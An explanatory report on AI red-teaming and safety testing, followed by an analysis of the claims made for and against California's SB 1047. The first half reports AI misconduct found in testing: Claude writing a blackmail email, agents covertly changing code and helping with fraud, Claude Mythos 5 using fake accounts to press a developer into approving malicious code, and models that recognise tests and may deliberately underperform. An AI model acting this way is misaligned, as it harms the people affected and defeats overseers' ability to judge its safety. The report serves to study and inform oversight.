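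Two of the developers had teams working for six or seven months before release, while crowd workers and contest participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. In one exercise, crowd workers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harmful output because it was easy to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untried. Only three of the six exercises led to specific published examples of harmful behaviour. One developer released a full set of 38,961 attacks, but nobody published the complete cost of an exercise.

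The papers varied just as much. In 20, people attacked the models by hand, and in 42, they had help from AI. Another 14 used automated search to alter a prompt until the model failed, and 28 targeted a particular weak point in the system. Two-thirds studied only risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Far fewer (19) studied only harms that almost everyone agrees a model should never cause, such as leaking private information. A policymaker worried about leaks would learn little from most papers with "red-teaming" in the title.

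All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a display that makes people feel safe without protecting them. The finding about releases is weaker than it looks because they drew their cases from public reports and news stories, and a company that quietly dropped a model after a bad result would have had little reason to publicise it. The cases also date from 2023 or earlier. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by October 2026 Dario Amodei was listing the delay of the model Mythos among the costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety.

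Feffer and colleagues also report that, in every case, red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The exercises were therefore worth doing, but it is a mistake to treat them as proof of safety.

CSET gives an example of how this mistake happens, drawing on a workshop it held in December 2024. A company announces that it "will red-team this AI model for safety", meaning it will try to measure how safe the model is. Listeners take this as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. But red-teaming, like taking a temperature, doesn't improve anything unless somebody acts on the result. CSET had already warned in 2023 that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe and secure.

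### The case for a loose definition

Legislators may still be right to leave "red-teaming" loosely defined, because testing methods change faster than laws. Testers in 2023 mostly typed prompts into chatbots. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that ran commands on computers and exchanged messages with one another. A 2023 law that defined red-teaming as an attempt to get forbidden text out of a chatbot would not have covered most of what went wrong in the Hugging Face incident. A strict definition can also turn into a checklist, which gives companies no reason to run tests beyond those listed.

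Feffer and colleagues found that when NIST asked for comments, even firms with experience of red-teaming wanted more concrete guidance. Some companies may still like a loose definition because it lets them choose easy tests. CSET adds that a testing requirement without a common definition can be interpreted in many different ways.

The argument about speed applies to methods but hardly at all to reporting. Whatever the method, a developer can report who attacked the model, what access they had, how long they spent, what would have counted as success, what they found and what the developer changed as a result. Feffer and colleagues propose a longer list of such questions, which also covers the version of the model and the safeguards already in place. A law could require developers to answer these questions without specifying any tests, so the requirement would not go out of date when the methods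 did.

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Red-teaming is one way to evaluate a model. Participants in CSET's workshop found the boundary between red-teaming and ordinary capability testing particularly unclear, and many writers use the terms interchangeably. For policy, asking which question a test was meant to answer is more useful than deciding which term applies.

| What the test is about | Question | Reassuring result | Another possible explanation |
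|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model do this? | It fails | The testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts |
| Tendency | Does it do this when it could do something else? | It behaves well | It recognised the test |
| Safeguards | Can people get past the protections? | Nobody does | A real attacker would have more skill or patience |

The same output can mean different things in different tests. A model's refusal to answer a question about a dangerous virus is a good result in a test of safeguards but barely informative in a test of capability, since the model may know the answer. RAND's 2024 exercise on biological attacks mixed the two kinds of test. CSET suggests that to find out whether safeguards work, testers should also test a version of the model without safeguards and compare the results.

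Anthropic's blackmail experiment tested whether Claude would write a threatening email, since nobody doubted that it could. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have since described four more failures in simulated high-stakes settings, including agents that covertly changed code and agents that helped users commit fraud. In its June 2026 progress report, METR likewise separates whether agents would attempt harmful actions from whether they could succeed. It plots real incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and by how deceptive it was.

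### Why a failed attempt proves less than a successful one

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can find a serious flaw in a piece of software. If it finds one, the argument that it has the capability is short:

1. The model found the flaw in the test.
2. It did so by analysing the software, and did not copy the answer from somewhere or fool the scorer.
3. A model that finds a flaw in this way is able to find such flaws, at least under the conditions of the test.

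Testers can check the second premise by reading the logs, and the third is close to a truism. If the model finds nothing, the argument that it lacks the capability has a much weaker premise:

1. The model did not find the flaw in any attempt.
2. If it had been able to find the flaw, at least one of these attempts would have succeeded.
3. So the model is not able to find it.

The test does not support the second premise. That premise is true only if the testers tried often enough and gave the model tools and instructions as good as a determined user's, and if the model performed as well as it could. If the conclusion is meant to cover the whole time the model is in use, it also requires that nobody later finds a better way to use the model.

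Even the number of attempts is a bigger problem than it seems. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to make a model misbehave has a 3% chance of success, there is about a 5% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. By the usual 95% confidence standard, 100 failures in a row therefore can't rule out success rates below about 3%. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, testers who make 100 attempts will see no successes 99% of the time, but users who make a million similar attempts after release will succeed about 100 times.

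The same asymmetry applies to safeguards, since a failed attack shows only that this attacker didn't get past them. As CSET points out, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. Tests of a model's tendencies are harder to interpret, whether the result is good or bad. Even a bad result, such as Claude's blackmail, doesn't show how often a model would behave that way in ordinary use.

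Failed attempts can still be good evidence if something else supports the second premise. A model that fails at much easier versions of a task probably can't do the hard version. Skilled testers who find nothing after months with a model provide stronger evidence than contestants who find nothing in 50 minutes. Experience after release also helps, because users make far more attempts than any tester could. But a company that uses a new model only internally has no such record.

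A model can be too capable for existing tests to find its limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on what Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could do. The model completed some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR reported that the tasks could not give an upper bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on mistakes it had seen the model make, such as misreading detailed instructions, and partly on the trend in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

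### Models that notice the test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that does may behave better than it would in real use, or perform worse on a task than it could, and either would make it look safer than it is.

A dispute in October 2026 shows why this is hard to resolve. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' greater awareness of being evaluated.

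An improvement in test results should carry over to real use if it comes from training, but much of it may not if it comes from the model recognising that it is being tested. Running the same tests again can't show which explanation is right, because both predict good behaviour in them. Testers need other evidence, such as records of real use or tests that the model has more trouble recognising.

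Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better, since the model might also misbehave because the situation resembles fiction. Still, a policymaker should treat good behaviour in a test as weaker evidence than it was a few years ago, when models recognised tests less often.

### How rules turn results into evidence

Companies' safety frameworks mostly work by setting a level of capability that would call for stronger safeguards, then testing each new model against it. The rule for handling unclear results matters a great deal. A company could add safeguards only when a test shows that the model has the capability, or it could add them unless tests can rule the capability out, as Anthropic did for biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4. Failing to elicit a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it, so the first rule lets a company skip safeguards because its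 tests were weak. This gives the company a reason not to test very hard.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is an attempt to deal with this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to evaluate a model's capabilities and its tendencies, which the code calls "propensities". They also agree to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out what the model can do and to reduce the risk that it deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. They have to leave a safety margin when they decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. In effect, the code requires evidence for the second premise of the argument from failure, which the Act itself barely addresses.

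The code has two weaknesses. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, though they must justify them to the EU's AI Office. They must also normally bring in independent evaluators, but they don't have to if the new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

American state laws require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach. Neither law specifies which tests to run, so a developer could comply by honestly reporting a weak one. Readers of these summaries therefore have to judge the tests themselves.

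Testing duties also tend to apply when a company releases a model, although a model can do damage before then. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The assessment was a pilot, and the companies took part voluntarily.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning than these rules require, so readers can see how it uses test results in a safety argument. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model called Model 2, among others. The section on misalignment rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably couldn't do much harm unnoticed. Others are that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that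 safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

Anthropic supports the claim about undetected misalignment with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of the finished models. It says that each line makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the four are largely independent. But experience with earlier models probably comes partly from tests, so if models can recognise tests, more than one line of evidence is weaker. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

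In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

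This agreement holds only while models lack the capability to cause a catastrophe. A model without that capability is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies, but models are improving quickly, and the time horizons METR measures were doubling every few months. Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the safety argument has to rest on alignment and safeguards, the parts METR found least convincing. The capability argument also depends on what models have failed to do, and in June METR could not find an upper bound for Mythos 5 with its own tasks. METR had other grounds for thinking the model limited, so its conclusion may well be right, but those grounds are weaker for Model 2, which had no record of public use.

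In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary of it counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

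Short accounts of the August report leave out much of this. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) correctly reported that Anthropic had raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. But it described a model tampering with an organisation's systems as one of the "smaller hazards", while Anthropic's claims about misaligned models concern catastrophic harm. A reader might think that METR had later agreed about something minor. Mowshowitz did better in a ten-word heading on the review, mentioning both that METR questioned the methodology and that it affirmed the risk was low. But the heading omits METR's reason for thinking the risk low, which an official needs to know how long that conclusion will hold.

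A summary for a minister could give the reason in two sentences: "METR, an outside group that read Anthropic's internal report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. METR did not think Anthropic's evidence could rule out misalignment, so this judgement may not apply to more capable models."

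### Who checks the checker

The minister might also ask how independent METR was. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The veto still matters a little, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have let a harsher review appear.

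Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess. But the company still chooses its evaluators, and they depend on it for access.

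Better access has already led to a less reassuring finding. Anthropic said in its August report that its models had not reached its threshold for automated research, defined as a doubling of the pace of AI progress, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company expressed less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

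Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of it was also open to several interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which officials can use to see which conclusions they are taking on trust.

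## Technical claims in the debate over California's SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to requiring AI developers to assess their most powerful models for catastrophic risks. Much of the dispute over the bill, SB 1047, was about what its text meant, so readers can check many of the claims on both sides against the version that was current when the claim was made. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists at least six amended versions between May and late August, and these changes could make a claim that was fair in May false by September.

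### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied mainly to developers of very large and expensive models, which it called "covered models". Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

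The bill also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that ran very large computing clusters had to identify customers who used enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, according to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024). Anthropic gave it measured support after legislators adopted some of the company's amendments. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

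### Whom the thresholds covered

SB 1047 used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. For a language model, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

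6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so this model is above the European threshold. California's threshold was 10^26 operations, nearly three times the number needed to train this model.

SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training computation also cost more than $100 million at market prices. Suppose a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. It does 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. If the rental price halves, the same training run costs about $69 million and the bill no longer covers the model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the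 $100 million threshold.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would burden startups. It pointed out that investors had given many AI startups well over $100 million to train their models. But the bill counted the cost of computation for a single model, which is usually much less than a company's total funding.

The firm also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded "this threshold" and that the number of covered models would probably triple within a year. It meant the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to people who fine-tuned (trained further) a model that was already covered. The models it counted, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, were new models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the bill covered none of them.

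Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger case when it complained that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The bill then had no dollar minimum for fine-tuning, so a smaller company might have been able to afford 3 × 10^25 operations as computing became cheaper. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary that mostly defends the bill, treats this complaint as a misreading. Yet legislators added a $10 million minimum later that month, which suggests that they saw some merit in the complaint.

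Supporters overstated their case too. In a letter of 1 July to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds young companies, Wiener (2024) wrote that "startups aren't covered by the bill". The bill had no exemption for startups, and it would have regulated Anthropic, which Kohler calls a startup. Wiener could accurately have said that a developer had no duties under the bill until it spent $100 million on computation for one new model or used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model already covered. These thresholds excluded nearly all startups at the time.

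*SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, mistakenly put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model, an error in the bill's favour. According to data that Andreessen Horowitz cited, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had already used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was at most a little over three times higher. The firm also cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer at 3.6 × 10^25 operations would reach the threshold in about nine months.

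### Compute as a proxy for risk

Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and a developer can calculate the amount before training starts, when there is no model to test. A training run of this size has to be planned, and the thousands of chips it needs are hard to hide. A high threshold also spares developers of models below it the paperwork. Wiener defended 10^26 operations as the threshold because it left out models that, on current evidence, couldn't cause critical harm.

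The main argument against a compute threshold is that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Better algorithms let developers get the same performance with less training compute, and developers can improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to work on each answer. The committee's staff acknowledged that the threshold could be wrong in either direction, because a 10^25 model might one day be able to cause critical harm while 10^26 models might prove harmless.

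Andreessen Horowitz compared the threshold to American export controls from the 1990s, which restricted supercomputers by speed and would now apply to a smartphone. That is a good reason to update a threshold, and the bill provided for updates from 2027. The firm replied that these updates had no "requirements or guardrails", but the June text required them to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards.

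In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on model size. He wrote that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the "most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

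Newsom was right that a compute threshold misses some dangerous models. A small model built for biology could be more dangerous than a large chatbot, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. But this supports regulating more models, while his objection about basic functions supports regulating fewer uses. After the veto, Senator Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

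The two objections are compatible if the state can judge each system by its actual risk, as Newsom wanted. However, somebody has to test a system to learn its risk, so a law still needs a rule about who must test. SB 1047 used compute and cost to decide that, then left it to the developer to assess how dangerous the model was. In his message, Newsom presented the threshold and the evaluation of risk as alternatives, although the bill contained both.

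An earlier draft was closer to what Newsom asked for. Until June, it let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" for a large model that lacked hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because developers had to determine before training whether a model qualified, but couldn't do so without training it. The Chamber concluded that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models.

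That conclusion was false. The exemption was optional, a developer without one could train a model by following a safety protocol, and the draft included another check after training. Still, it made little sense to require a judgment about a model that did not exist yet, and the committee removed the exemption. Coverage then depended only on size and cost, which became Newsom's main complaint. The European law has kept a similar exception, which lets a provider argue that a model above 10^25 operations doesn't pose systemic risk.

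### The "kill switch"

The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", a requirement critics called a "kill switch". The dispute was about open-weight models, which anyone can download. If the requirement applied to downloaded copies, no developer could meet it, and releasing a covered model openly would effectively be illegal.

The 5 June text applied to copies held by the developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. It made an exception for certain licences, but the Chamber of Commerce fairly complained that the wording was hard to interpret. The committee rewrote the definition. Under the 20 June version, a developer had to be able to stop the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer".

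On 1 July Wiener wrote that this made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the phrase "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, so the duty extended to every covered model, whoever controlled it. Four days later the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) told a much larger audience, in an article for Fortune, that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community" and that people would hesitate to build on programs that somebody might delete.

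Wiener's reading was probably correct. The bill defined an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the condition that a derivative be under the developer's control applied to downloaded copies. But the text was not "crystal clear", because a reader had to combine two definitions to see this. Brookings also considers that version of the text ambiguous. Li's fear depended on the less likely reading, but she presented it as a certainty.

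In August legislators added "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model" as well. After that, the bill clearly did not require developers to be able to shut down copies they didn't control. Some press reports still left out this condition. On 28 August, for example, Fortune (2024) described "a kill switch that could turn off their technology at any time".

Wiener also overstated his case when he claimed that the bill "does nothing to stifle" open-source development. The final text required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down the resources their biggest customers used to train or run models, including any they had downloaded. More importantly, developers who released a model openly still had a duty of care. Brookings reports that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might have found it careless to release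 a model with dangerous capabilities. The bill could therefore have discouraged some open releases, through liability rather than the shutdown requirement.

### Who answered for modified models

A company that trains a model may have little idea what other people will turn it into. According to Brookings, the 16 May version of the bill would have let someone alter another developer's model indefinitely without liability passing to them. Critics were right to object to this.

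Under the text of 5 June, a model fine-tuned with more than 25% of the computation used in its original training no longer counted as a derivative of the original. The committee replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, above which whoever did the fine-tuning became the responsible developer. The $10 million minimum came in August.

The committee's staff doubted that even the new threshold was workable. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance indicated that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, roughly one 65-millionth of that amount. Yet the original developer would remain responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model using nearly a third of the computation needed to train the smallest covered model. The staff wrote that it was "not clear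 that this is possible".

Li had a similar concern, writing that the bill "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer" when somebody misuses a model. Li did not mention that the original developer was liable only for failing in its own duties. Andreessen Horowitz went further and wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. That was false, since the duties fell only on developers, whom the bill defined as those who had done enough training or fine-tuning to pass the thresholds.

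The final text narrowed liability to harms caused or materially enabled by the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model. It also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer was responsible for any fine-tuned version that cost less than $10 million to make. But the bill's definition of a derivative covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out cheap fine-tuning, which is the easiest way to remove a model's safeguards. The legislators probably intended Mowshowitz's version, but a defendant's lawyer would have relied on the literal wording.

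### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The bill's critics often wrote that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that a model was safe. No developer could do that, because tests can't establish that a model has no dangerous capability.

An April draft of the bill (California Legislature, 2024) exempted a model only if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. By June the standard was "reasonable assurance", and the bill specified that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". A group of researchers at Caltech nevertheless called the required confidence "virtually impossible", according to Brookings. The bill no longer contained anything as strict as a duty to guarantee safety, which would indeed have been impossible to meet.

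Andreessen Horowitz made a better objection, that the bill stated what "reasonable assurance" did not mean without defining it. A company deciding whether to release a model would have had little guidance.

In August legislators changed the standard to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. It means the caution that a prudent person would use in the circumstances, and courts have applied it for centuries. The bill listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. Mowshowitz reports that many of the August changes followed Anthropic's suggestions. Brookings thinks misrepresentation of the old standard also helped to get rid of it, and expects the new one would have meant less rigour but more legal certainty.

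On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, still claiming that it was "demanding unrealistic guarantees." This was false, because by then the bill required only reasonable care.

Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, wrote to the Speaker of the State Assembly on 19 August that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". This objection applied to the new wording too. If experts don't agree on what a good test is, a court will struggle to decide whether a developer tested with reasonable care. Supporters could answer that a court would face the same question under existing negligence law after a disaster, but without a written protocol to examine.

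### What the perjury clause meant

Until August, the bill required a senior officer of the company to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied. The certificate also had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them. Y Combinator told founders that developers could go to jail under the clause "simply for failing to anticipate misuse".

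That was false. In California a person commits perjury by wilfully stating something as true while knowing it to be false. An officer who honestly but wrongly predicted that a model was safe would not have committed a crime. Wiener wrote in the July letter that good-faith mistakes are not perjury.

But Wiener also called it "misleading" for Andreessen Horowitz to have written that the bill created criminal liability "in some cases". The firm was right, because lying on the certificate would have been a crime. In its reply, the firm accepted that perjury requires knowing that a statement is false, but argued that officers would still worry about swearing to forecasts. It said their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, and regulators would learn little from the result. This was a fair objection to the clause. The firm then weakened this objection by suggesting that an officer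 might be prosecuted for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood", which again ignored that requirement.

Legislators removed the penalty of perjury in August and kept civil liability for false statements. Brookings doubts that the change would have mattered much in practice, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and find them hard to prove.

### "Light touch" and other supporters' claims

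Wiener described SB 1047 as a "light touch" bill, and the committee's staff wrote that its requirements were "not onerous". *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". These judgements depend on what the bill is compared with. It was light compared with the rules for medicines and aircraft, which need approval before sale, but heavy compared with those for the rest of the software industry, which has few duties before release. The yearly audit would have been a real expense, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, and a first violation that caused harm could have cost 10% of the price of the computation, or at least $10 million for a covered model.

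Supporters also claimed, more specifically, that the bill created no licensing regime. This was true of the final text but less clearly true in June, when the committee's staff made the claim. The same staff proposed amendments that would have required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. A company that can't release its product without a certificate might reasonably call that a licence. Legislators later dropped the certificate and kept the yearly audit.

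The claim that large companies had already promised to do what the bill required was partly right. They had publicly committed to safety testing, but the bill added outside audits, incident reports and penalties.

Wiener's account of enforcement was wrong. The July letter stated that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to the committee's June summary, some remedies were available when there was only an imminent threat to public safety, and the summary listed no harm requirement for the civil penalty. Legislators did not limit that penalty to cases of harm or imminent risk until August. The final bill still let the Attorney General sue before any harm for an injunction, a court order to stop or fix a violation, so Brookings overstated the limits when it later wrote that the Attorney General could sue only once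 critical harm had happened or was imminent.

Both sides also misdescribed the bill's reach outside California. Y Combinator wrote that companies elsewhere would be free from its burdens, and Wiener replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state. The bill's definition of a developer mentioned neither location nor doing business in California, though other law would have limited how far the state could enforce the bill.

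### Disagreements that the text could not settle

Some opponents described the bill accurately but objected to what it did. NetChoice (2024), in a joint letter with other groups, wrote that the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". The bill did regulate development, which supporters thought necessary because a developer can prevent some harms that nobody else can. Opponents thought the law should punish the person who does harm. No amendment could have satisfied both sides without making it a different bill.

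Li and Lofgren also wanted legislators to deal with present harms such as deepfakes. According to Kohler, Wiener answered that other bills covered many of these. Lofgren and Eshoo added that AI safety was a matter for the federal government, and that stricter control of physical materials would do more to prevent biological weapons than limits on models. People who have read the same text can disagree about all of this, partly because they make different predictions and partly because they care about different risks.

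Both sides used polls to show that the public agreed with them. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that SB 1047 would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. In three polls that summer, between 59% and 70% supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce told its respondents that a new state agency would determine how companies could develop AI, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave the state. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

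The institute's description was accurate but omitted every drawback of the bill and every argument against it. The Chamber's was worse because it included a false statement about small startups. Neither poll is good evidence of what Californians thought, since most respondents had probably learned about the bill from the question.

### How Li's article reached Congress

Li's article appeared on 6 August, and CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* repeated its main claims the next day. On 15 August Lofgren, Eshoo and six other Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed". By 26 August Fortune (2024), which had published Li's article, had reported that Pelosi and the other members sided with Li.

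The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, reports that the members' letter and Pelosi's statement both cited Li's article prominently. Lovely strongly opposed the veto, but quotes Pelosi directly, describing Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". In the quoted passage, Pelosi relied on Li's reputation, although Li's article had made claims about the kill switch and liability that readers could compare with the bill.

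An expert's standing is weak evidence about what a bill means, and equally eminent researchers disagreed with Li. Bengio (2024) called the bill "technically sound" in Fortune nine days after Li's article. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered the kill-switch claim directly, pointing out that the duty did not apply to open models outside the original developer's control. By contrast, Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the members of Congress from a co-sponsor of the bill, opened by accusing them of obstructing the state while Congress was gridlocked.

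According to Lovely, neither Fortune nor the members mentioned that Li had founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2024) reported after the veto that this company, World Labs, had raised $230 million. This interest doesn't weaken Li's arguments, but readers asked to trust an expert's judgement should know about it. The same applies to Anthropic, which supporters cited as evidence that the bill was workable. The bill would have regulated Anthropic, and the company had asked for the change that weakened enforcement before harm occurs.

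Not all the members relied on Li. Lofgren (2024) wrote to Wiener on 7 August, the day after the article appeared, and cited the experience of the House science committee. In their letter of 19 August, which did not cite Li, Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that the bill had just changed substantially, praised some of the amendments, and explained which of their objections remained. Their letter is a better model for a legislator than Pelosi's statement or the Chamber's September request because they checked their objections against the new text.

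### The working group's report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked Li and other experts to help develop new guardrails. Li led the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended more transparency from developers, whistleblower protections, outside assessment of models and a system for reporting incidents. It did not endorse any particular bill.

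Li had called SB 1047's threshold "arbitrary". The working group viewed compute more favourably, as a practical starting point that legislators should usually combine with other measures and be able to update.

Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The new law settled most of the disputes over SB 1047 by leaving out the provisions that had caused them.

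| Disputed point | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | All developers of covered models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to stop models they control | No such duty |
| Modified models | Whoever fine-tunes takes over above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | No separate threshold |
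| Standard of safety | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| False statements | Civil liability | Civil penalty, except for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Maximum civil penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

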